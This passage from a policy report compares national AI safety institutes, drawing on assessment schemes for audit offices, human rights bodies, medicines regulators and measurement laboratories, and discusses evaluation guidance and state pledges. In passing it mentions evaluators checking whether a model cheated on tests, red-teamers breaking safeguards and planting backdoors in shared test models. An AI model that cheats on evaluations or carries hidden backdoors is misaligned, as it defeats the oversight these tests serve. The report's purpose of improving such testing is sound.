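The main international AI indices describe or score whole countries rather than institutes. The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI research institute, has sections on national strategies, AI sovereignty, lawmaking and public investment, but none on safety institutes. Its timeline of major policy news in 2025 omits the renaming of the British and American institutes.

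The chapter mostly reports which AI policies exist and how much governments spend on AI. It records which countries have an AI strategy, but Stanford HAI warns that these data show what governments have published rather than how well they have carried it out. It also reports $1.6 billion in British public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024. That figure covers AI of every kind and would not include the salaries of government testers, because salaries are not contracts. The American total of $20.4 billion includes grants as well as contracts, so the two totals are not equivalent.

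Stanford HAI also uses the number of state-backed AI supercomputers as a rough sign of a region's high-end computing. By 2025, there were 44 in Europe and Central Asia and two in South Asia. The count doesn't show whether any safety institute may use the machines.

Three other indices also score countries, so a country could do well on any of them with a weak institute. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index mainly measures how prepared governments are to use AI. The AGILE Index combines a country's level of AI development with its governance, and the Global Index on Responsible AI covers government frameworks, government actions and the work of other organisations.

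The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries records, as yes-or-no items, whether each country has an institute and whether that institute has earmarked funding. It doesn't measure how much money the institute receives or how well it performs.

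## How do other fields compare public bodies built on different models?

Governments have long organised audit offices, human rights institutions, medicines regulators and measurement laboratories in different ways. International organisations in each field assess these bodies despite the differences, and none relies mainly on counting staff, money or reports.

| Field | Bodies covered | Who assesses them | Form of the result |
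|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit | Courts, boards and single auditors | The office itself, its peers, outside experts or a mix | Up to 25 scores from 0 to 4, with no total |
| Human rights | Commissions, ombudsmen and research institutes | A committee of peers, with UN support | A or B status |
| Medicines | A country's whole regulatory system | The country itself, then a World Health Organization team | Maturity level from 1 to 4 |
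| Measurement | National laboratories and others they designate | The laboratories, by measuring the same object | A difference and its uncertainty |

### National audit offices

A national audit office checks how a government spends public money. France's is a court, Japan's is a board, and Britain's has a single head, the Comptroller and Auditor General. Unlike most other audit offices, some audit courts can hold officials personally liable for money they spent unlawfully.

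INTOSAI, the international association of audit offices, has one method for assessing all of them, the *Supreme Audit Institutions Performance Measurement Framework* (2025). It has 25 indicators in six areas, including independence, audit quality and staff training. Three indicators apply only to offices that are courts, and the other 22 apply to all offices. Each indicator has two to four parts, called dimensions, and each dimension has a list of criteria. For example, one dimension for courts has eight criteria on the skills and supervision of the people who check public accounts. A court that meets all eight scores 4, and one that meets six or seven scores 3.

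Assessment is voluntary, and the head of the office decides whether to have one. The head and the assessors agree in advance which indicators apply. The assessors then read documents, interview staff and examine a sample of audit files, usually from the latest completed financial year. They score the indicators and explain the scores in a report. INTOSAI strongly recommends that an independent reviewer then check whether the assessors applied the method correctly, and that offices repeat the assessment every three to five years.

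Audit offices use different names for similar work, so assessors classify an audit by its purpose. The same rule would help with AI safety institutes, which use the word "evaluation" in different ways.

An office with no judicial powers gets "not applicable" rather than zero on the three court indicators, and the same goes for any other work outside its mandate. For example, suppose an indicator has three dimensions and an office scores 4 on two of them. If it scores zero on the third, the indicator gets a 2 under INTOSAI's conversion table. If the third is not applicable, the assessors leave it out and the indicator gets a 4.

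INTOSAI counts an individual criterion as met if it doesn't apply, so an audit office could gain by presenting its failures as inapplicable. To guard against this, INTOSAI treats the absence of something the office ought to have, such as a strategic plan, as a failure. An office whose mandate falls short of good practice also gets a low score for its mandate, so the gap still appears in the results. Counting inapplicable criteria as met can still make a score too high. Where the result looks misleading, assessors may mark the whole indicator as not applicable.

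INTOSAI does not add an audit office's scores into a total, because some indicators matter more than others and their importance varies between offices and from year to year. The same principles of good auditing apply to every office, whatever its legal form and the kinds of audit it does.

Ruiz and Sprenglewski reported in *SAI PMF a tool for all SAIs, including jurisdictional SAIs!* that only 12 of the 96 offices assessed with the method so far followed the court model. Experts from France, Brazil, Greece and Madagascar helped to rewrite the court indicators for the 2022 version. A single measure of coverage did not suit all courts, because some have to check every public account while others may choose accounts according to risk. Assessors can now measure coverage in either of two ways.

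By August 2022, audit offices had finalised 99 assessment reports but published only 17, according to the IDI, the INTOSAI body that supports the assessments. The head of each office decides whether to publish, so the public reports may be more flattering than the rest. IDI warns in *About SAI PMF* that offices increasingly use only parts of the framework, which could undermine the method if they do it inconsistently.

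Outsiders do compare the scores available to them. PASAI's *SAI PMF Regional Report* analyses the results of 20 Pacific audit offices by region and income level, and an aid review by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, tabulates Pacific scores. Such comparisons are more trustworthy when assessors examine actual audit files than when they rely on a questionnaire. IDI's *Increased focus on quality is needed* found in a global survey that offices which had adopted the international standards did not always apply them systematically.

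### Human rights institutions

National human rights institutions promote and protect human rights in different ways. An ombudsman may spend most of the year on complaints from the public, while a research institute mainly publishes studies and advises the government. To be accredited, both must meet the Paris Principles, a set of minimum standards that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993.

A committee of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) reviews each institution. Its members come from institutions in Africa, the Americas, Asia Pacific and Europe, and they look at compliance on paper and in practice, according to Asia Pacific Forum's *Assisting members with international accreditation*. According to a UN report, the UN human rights office is the committee's secretariat.

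An institution applies with a statement of compliance and supporting documents. After the committee makes its recommendation, the institution has 28 days to respond. A 16-member bureau then makes the final decision within another 21 days, and the committee's report becomes public, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*. The committee reviews each institution every five years, or sooner if its circumstances change in a way that might affect compliance.

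Institutions receive A status if they comply fully and B status if they comply partially. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) listed 91 with A status in November 2024. The grade helps determine whether an institution can take part independently in the work of the UN Human Rights Council.

Institutions of every type must be independent. GANHRI's guidance on the principles asks for widely advertised vacancies and a transparent way of appointing leaders, and it does not allow government representatives on the governing body to vote. An institution's form and mix of work may vary. An A rating therefore shows that an institution meets the standard, but not whether it can handle more complaints or do better research than another with the same rating.

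The committee's reforms suggest some of its weaknesses. According to the UN, the committee introduced an appeal process, a more rigorous review of applications and more focused recommendations in 2008. GANHRI (2023) announced that institutions with either grade could now face a special review or suspension, and that the committee could recommend removing their status. The members evidently wanted a stricter process, but the reforms don't show how often the earlier process gave the wrong grade.

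Peer reviewers understand the work, but they have a reason to be lenient because their own institutions will be reviewed too. They also have a reason to be strict, since an A would be worth less to them if every institution had one.

### Medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed regulators since 1997, starting with vaccines, according to *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)* from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. WHO's current method, the Global Benchmarking Tool, assesses a country's whole regulatory system. WHO (2019) distinguishes this system from the national regulatory authority, the institution that ensures medicines are safe and effective.

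The distinction matters in countries that divide the work between agencies. In Germany, the Paul Ehrlich Institute approves vaccines and another federal agency approves most other medicines, so an assessment of either agency alone would make Germany appear to leave some of the work undone.

WHO's assessors look at eight functions: approving products, monitoring side effects, checking products on the market, licensing businesses, inspecting them, laboratory testing, overseeing clinical trials and releasing batches of vaccine. They also assess the legal and organisational framework that supports these functions. Their assessment tool has about 300 indicators, according to the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for it.

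WHO (2019) assigns each detailed item to one of four maturity levels and labels it critical or non-critical. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2, it partially performs the essential functions. At level 3, its system is stable and works well, and at level 4, the system is advanced and keeps improving. WHO notes that countries below level 3 can still ensure product quality if they rely on regulators at levels 3 and 4. A country gets separate levels for medicines and vaccines, so it can be better at regulating one than the other.

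WHO assesses the same functions and items in every country, but lets each country decide how many bodies do the work. The country first assesses itself. After a check of its answers and a preliminary visit, a WHO team carries out the formal assessment. The country then gets a development plan, a follow-up visit and, later, another assessment. WHO's manual (2023) also covers decentralised systems, conflicts of interest and complaints.

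PAHO's *New revision of WHO Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT)* explains that WHO has written a fact sheet for every detailed item to make ratings more consistent. By the end of 2019, 26 countries had been formally assessed and another 54 had used the tool to assess themselves with WHO's help. WHO publishes the names of the most advanced regulators, most recently in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026). If a country is missing from the list, a reader cannot tell from the list alone whether WHO placed it at level 1 or never assessed it.

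### National measurement institutes

NIST, which hosts the US centre, and LNE, a member of France's INESIA, already take part in a scheme for comparing measurement laboratories. In October 1999, the directors of national laboratories began signing CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003). They wanted countries to accept certificates from each other's laboratories, so that exporters would not have to get the same instrument checked twice.

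The laboratories earn this trust by measuring the same thing. One of them might send a metal weight to each participant in turn. Each weighs it with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty, the margin within which it expects the true value to lie. The organisers usually combine the results into a reference value and publish each laboratory's difference from it:

difference = laboratory's value − reference value

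They also publish the uncertainty of that difference. Suppose the reference value is 100.000 grams. If one laboratory reports 100.002 grams and its difference has an uncertainty of 0.003 grams, it agrees with the reference. A laboratory that reports 100.010 grams with the same uncertainty disagrees with the reference, so it has to find its mistake or claim less precision in future.

*The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, from Ireland's standards authority (NSAI), calls the result of such comparisons the "degree of equivalence" of national standards. Each laboratory also lists what it can measure and how precisely, and other laboratories review these claims before the claims go into a public database. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and over 24,000 capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation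 and Operation* (2016).

The laboratories measure the same object and report the result in the same way, but they may differ in size, legal form, staff and equipment. A country can also use several laboratories, each for different kinds of measurement. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) reports 258 institutes in the arrangement, including 152 that joined because a signatory designated them. None receives an overall score. A laboratory may be excellent at measuring mass but unable to measure radiation.

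Laboratory comparison is the only one of the four schemes whose published results show how reliable they are, because they include uncertainties. Nobody appears to have published how often two independent teams would give the same audit office, human rights institution or medicines regulator the same score. Laboratories know when they are being compared, however, and may work more carefully than they would for an ordinary customer.

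### What would carry over to AI safety institutes

The audit offices' "not applicable" rule would be the easiest to borrow. Under it, assessors of Japan's institute in 2024 would have marked research as not applicable and recorded the institute's narrow mandate separately. Now that the institute is responsible for evaluating models, assessors could fairly give it a low score if it did not evaluate them.

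Special indicators for each type of institute would be harder to write. INTOSAI could test its court indicators with several courts, but only Canada and Singapore have institutes that mainly fund or host research. Indicators for that type would in practice describe those two institutes, and each would have a strong interest in the wording.

Assessing the whole system, as WHO does, would help with France and the United States, where several agencies share the work. Assessors could give France credit for LNE's testing without attributing it to INESIA's secretariat. But they would need to see the work, and an intelligence agency such as the NSA is unlikely to show a foreign team how it tests AI models, even under a confidentiality agreement that might be enough for a medicines regulator.

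The human rights standard of independence from government does not fit AI safety institutes well, since they benefit from being close to government. A narrower standard could still be useful. It might cover whether an institute can publish findings that embarrass ministers, and whether it takes money from companies whose models it tests.

GANHRI reviews institutions every five years and also when their circumstances change. The second kind of review would suit AI safety institutes better. A routine review of the US centre in 2025 would have missed the loss of two directors and the halt in reports on American models the following year, and the next would not have been due until 2030.

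AI safety institutes could also copy the measurement laboratories by all testing the same model, as members of the International Network have begun to do in joint exercises. An open-weight model would suit this best because every institute would have the same version, whereas a developer may update a closed model between tests.

Choosing a reference value to compare results against is a bigger problem. A weight has a true mass, and laboratories that measure it well should get similar answers. But when testers look for weaknesses in a model, the best team may get the most unusual answer. If nine institutes fail to break a safeguard and the tenth breaks it in an hour, their average result is no guide to how safe the model is.

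One solution would be to plant flaws in a model and count how many each institute found. If the organisers hid ten backdoors, an institute that found eight would have done better than one that found three, whatever their budgets. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the exercise would measure only testing, not an institute's ability to write standards or choose research projects.

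The small number of institutes would also make peer review difficult. If each of the International Network's ten members were reviewed every two years by a panel of four members, each member would have to serve on two panels a year, which would be a heavy burden for an institute as small as South Korea's. If every panel also needed a member from each region, Kenya would have to serve each time because it is the only African member, even though it has no institute.

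Detailed criteria are hard to keep up to date because AI changes so quickly. INTOSAI took six years to produce its audit framework, from the decision to develop it in 2010 to its endorsement in 2016, with more than 20 trial assessments and several rounds of consultation. The British institute's cyber ranges became too easy within months, whereas a steel weight can serve for decades. If institutes took six years to agree on which cyber tests a good evaluator should run, the tests would be out of date by the time they finished.

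Criteria about how an institute works would last longer. Assessors could ask how quickly it replaces a test that models have learned to solve, or whether someone other than the tester checks the results. They could review an institute's mandate and legal powers every few years, but repeat the shared tests at least once a year and date every result.

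## Should institutes be compared only within their type?

Comparing institutes only within their type avoids comparing unlike bodies, but it allows very few comparisons and leaves some of the questions governments ask unanswered. Comparing one kind of work at a time across all institutes is usually a better way to learn what they can do.

### Four ways to compare

The simplest method is an overall index, which gives each institute a single score. People who divide up money or votes eventually need one number, and CSIS's proposal to give members of the International Network influence in proportion to their contributions would require something like it. Whoever builds an index must also choose a weight for each kind of work. Readers can dispute those weights if the builders publish them, whereas a minister who judges by general impression never has to reveal any.

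A second method compares evaluators only with evaluators, networks only with networks, and so on. The best argument for it is that similar institutes have similar problems. France and Germany both need to persuade existing agencies to release staff for joint work, so each could learn from the other. Neither would learn much about this from the British institute, which employs its own testers.

Comparing function by function means asking the same question about every institute, such as how well it can test an advanced model, regardless of its other work. This suits someone who needs help with a particular task. If a dangerous model came out, governments would want to know about every team that could test it, including a good team inside a standards body.

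The fourth method compares whole national systems, because a country's safety depends on more than its institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute. The same package included £295 million for related work outside the institute: £165 million for biosecurity (including a new laboratory), £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical computer systems.

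The United States also divides the work among several agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce, now led by the US centre, that tests AI for national security risks. Its experts come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health. Comparing only the British and American institutes would miss most of these people.

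It is hard to decide what to count as part of a national system. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that Canada's safety institute and three AI research institutes would together receive over C$200 million. Some of that money may pay for research that has little to do with safety.

### Testing the within-type rule

Twelve institutes make 66 pairs:

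12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66

Twelve institutes make 66 possible pairs. Sorting them into four types of three leaves three pairs within each type, or 12 in all, so comparing institutes only within their type would rule out the other 54 comparisons.

The twelve bodies classified earlier form uneven groups when sorted by staff or spending, or by mandate where that is unknown. Four are evaluators (Britain, the United States, South Korea and Australia), three are standards bodies (Japan, the EU and India), three are networks (France, Germany and China), and two mainly fund or host research (Canada and Singapore). Comparing bodies only within their type leaves 13 pairs. Canada and Singapore could be compared only with each other, so unless they tied, one would be the best of its type and the other the worst.

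Comparing institutes only within their type makes sense when the aim is to run an existing institute better, because a close study of two similar institutes may well be more informative than a table of twelve different ones. But a government that has not yet chosen a type wants to know whether it would get more from hiring testers or from paying universities, and the rule forbids that comparison.

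Many institutes also do work of more than one type. Besides its tests and grants, the AI Security Institute does its own research, including a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Its extra £120 million is partly for developing technical standards. The US centre tests models and, according to NIST, has also drafted guidance on automated tests.

A defender of within-type comparison could list a mixed institute under every type it fits. Britain's tests would then be compared with American tests, and its grants with Canadian grants. This works well, but it amounts to comparing institutes function by function.

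Institutes can also change type. If Germany's institute hired its own testers, it would move from the network group to the evaluator group. Its rank might then fall from first of three networks to last of five evaluators, even though it had become better at testing. Recording the date of each classification would explain the fall but not prevent it, and a government that cared about its rank would have a reason to delay hiring testers.

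A government could also describe its institute as whichever type made it look best. A defender of within-type comparison would answer that outsiders should assign the type under a fixed rule. This would stop the most blatant relabelling, but governments would still control much of the evidence used to assign the type.

### A worked function profile

A function profile gives a country a separate score for each kind of work its public bodies do on AI safety, with no total. The example below covers four countries with different types of institute. It illustrates the method and is not a rating, because a real assessment would require interviews and unpublished records.

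| Score | Evidence required, all of it public and less than two years old |
|---|---|
| 0 | An official source states that the country does not do this work |
| 1 | The country has a mandate, plan or budget for the work, or has taken part in a joint exercise |
| 2 | Its public bodies have finished such work or paid for it, for example a test, a guide or a round of grants |
| 3 | Someone outside its government has also used the work |
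| ? | The evidence is missing or unclear |

Countries score only a 1 for joint exercises, even those they led, because outsiders can't easily tell who did what. Research funding scores a 3 only if someone has used the research, because a grant doesn't guarantee a useful result. The brackets in the profile show who did the work.

| Kind of work | Britain | Japan | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
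| Testing the most advanced models | 3 (institute) | 1 (joint tests) | 1 (joint tests) | 1 (joint tests) |
| Testing other AI systems | ? | 2 (institute) | ? | 2 (LNE) |
| Writing guidance and test methods | 3 (institute) | 3 (institute and contractors) | 2 (institute) | 2 (INESIA and ANSSI) |
| Funding outside research | 2 (institute) | 1 (planned spending) | 2 (CIFAR) | 1 (Inria) |

Britain gets a 3 for testing because developers have credited its institute with finding vulnerabilities. It also gets a 3 for guidance because the International Network refers evaluators to a British method for drawing out a model's abilities. Japan's 3 is weaker because it depends on feedback from about ten companies on a testing tool. Canada's 2 for guidance comes from a single blog post, but many finished guides that nobody used would also get a 2. Because the scale is so coarse, the scores should always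 appear with their evidence.

A ranking by budget would put Britain first, Japan second because of its one-off supplementary money, and Canada third. France would be last or missing because INESIA has no published budget.

The profile ranks the institutes in a different order for most kinds of work. Japan has several times Canada's budget but scores the same on testing advanced models and lower on funding research. France shares the highest known score for testing other AI systems. Britain has the largest budget, but its score for that work is unknown.

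Adding up the known scores would give Britain 8, Japan 7, France 6 and Canada 5. But if Canada's unknown score were 3, Canada would move from last place to above Japan. Weighting can also change the ranking. If research funding counted three times, Canada would tie with Japan at 9 and France would drop to last. An overall index hides these choices in a single number, even if the weights are published somewhere.

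### Work done by another agency or a contractor

France's score of 2 for testing other AI systems belongs in a profile of France but not in one of INESIA, because the work is LNE's own. A profile of INESIA alone would have a 1 for joint tests of advanced models, a 2 for its short guide, and question marks for the rest. Both profiles are accurate, but only the profile of France helps someone who wants to know whether the country can test a medical device that uses AI.

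Canada's grants are different because the safety institute's budget pays for most of them, so the score can count for both Canada and its institute.

The study of 11 leading models by Toronto's Vector Institute is harder to score. If the government's safety programme paid for it, Canada's score for testing advanced models would rise from 1 to 2. If Vector did it independently, the study shows that Canada has people who can test models, but not that the government can ask them to. An assessor would have to see the funding agreement.

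A contractor's work should count towards an institute's capacity when a public body paid for it, because companies that use Japan's testing tool benefit from it no matter who wrote it. But this capacity can disappear when the contract ends, so an assessor should check how long the contract lasts and whether the institute's own staff could repair the tool. The institute also needs at least a few people who can recognise bad work before they pay for it.

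### Does the International Network's guidance make tests comparable?

Scores for testing would be more reliable if institutes tested models in the same way. The International Network completed its first guidance on this in July 2026, building on the US centre's draft. The guidance is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and companies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that Australia contributed through its new institute.

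The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, often with the help of another language model. Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then choose an existing test of that ability.

Next, they adjust their prompts and settings to suit the model. They must use different questions for this than for the final score, or they may fit the prompts to the answers. As a starting point, the members suggest examining two to five questions closely, using 70–80% for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators also keep full logs and read some of the model's answers to check whether it cheated or misunderstood the instructions.

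The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that works for one model may work badly for another. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still get different scores for the same model if one is better at writing prompts. Their records would at least help them find out why.

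Chance can also separate them. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the evaluators keep 25 for the final score. A model that answers 20 of these correctly scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, a measure of the score's uncertainty, runs from about 61% to 91%. The range narrows with more questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a range of 74% to 89%. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and advises evaluators to calculate how many questions they need.

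The guidance leaves out much of the hardest work, including building new tests, interpreting results, attacking safeguards, testing AI agents and measuring how much a model helps its user. Britain's Zero Energy test falls outside it both because the models acted as agents and because the institute built the network itself. The guidance makes simple tests more comparable, but it does little to help compare the institutes, since a small team with free software could follow most of it.

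Members have started to address some of the gaps. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint test of agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute expects the next shared guidance to focus particularly on agents. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) argues for more testing of whole applications, because these are what people use.

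Reporting is less settled. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately and state how uncertain the results are, but they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. A strict template would make reports easier to compare but might not suit unusual tests, while a loose one would let each institute leave out different details.

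### What states could pledge

A pledge to "maintain a capable institute" would not specify what the institute must be able to do, how well or how quickly. It would also leave unclear whether work by other agencies and contractors counted, and who would judge. A laboratory with 100 testers, an office that awards grants and a secretariat of five could all claim to comply. The Seoul statement was similarly open. CSIS pointed out that it set no specific goals or mechanisms for collaboration. That was enough for states to start working together, but a promise that other states had to check would need to be more specific.

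A pledge for one function could be much more exact. For example, a state might promise that by the end of 2028 its public bodies would be able to test a new model for cyber misuse within 30 days of getting access, and would do so at least four times a year. To check this, reviewers would need:

- a dated list of the tests and the bodies that ran them
- the number of specialists the state could assign to a test
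- the full logs of a few tests, chosen by the reviewers
- any contracts or foreign agreements that the testing depended on

To check a pledge to write guidance, reviewers would need the finished documents and the names of organisations that use them. For a pledge to fund research, they would need a list of grants that excludes money from other countries, and later some evidence that people had used the results.

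The 30 days should start when the state gets access because access may be out of its control. During the White House's intervention in autumn 2026, Britain could not have kept a promise to test every new American model before release. A state should have to report such an interruption promptly, but treating the interruption as a broken promise would be unfair.

Some of the evidence would be too sensitive to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to developers. Under a pledge, a state could publish the dates and subjects of its tests, show the logs to reviewers from other members, and give details of vulnerabilities only to the developers. It could leave out of the pledge any tests it could not show even to close allies.

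States might also promise whatever is easiest to count. The International Network warns that automated marking can lead evaluators to focus on abilities that machines can easily score, and pledges could have a similar effect on governments. Forty short automated tests would look more impressive in a pledge than one realistic cyber range that took five months to build. Shared tests with planted flaws would help correct this.

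### When a gap is acceptable

Not every country needs a high score for every kind of work. Variengien and Martinet suggested in *AI Safety Institutes* that countries might specialise by region or subject. Ten institutes that each built a cyber range would probably spend a lot of money learning much the same thing. One could instead build the range while another tested for biological risks and a third developed methods for testing agents.

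A low score is less worrying if another country has promised to do the work and share the results in time to act on them. Sharing is the difficult part because the results may contain company secrets or matter to national security, and institutes have different legal powers. Canada's partnership with Britain partly fills its gap in testing. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada has announced only that the two governments will explore coordinated evaluations, so Canada does not yet have a firm promise of results when it needs them.

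A second country should also be able to do the work, and its access should not depend on the same source. If Canada relied on both Britain and Australia to test American models, a request from the White House could stop both at once. Some duplication also helps catch errors, because if only one institute tests for a particular danger and makes a mistake, nobody else is likely to notice.

Some gaps are hard for another country to fill. Members of the International Network agree that tests should cover different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Kenya can judge better than Britain whether a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili, so leaving all testing to the largest institutes might miss risks that matter most to Kenyans.

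Every country also needs a few people of its own who can understand foreign results. The Canadian government could not learn from a British report on a cyber test which Canadian power stations are at risk or whom to warn first. In a function profile, Canada could keep its 1 for testing advanced models, since copying Britain's 3 would count the same testers twice. A note could give the name of the country that had agreed to share results and the date the agreement ends.
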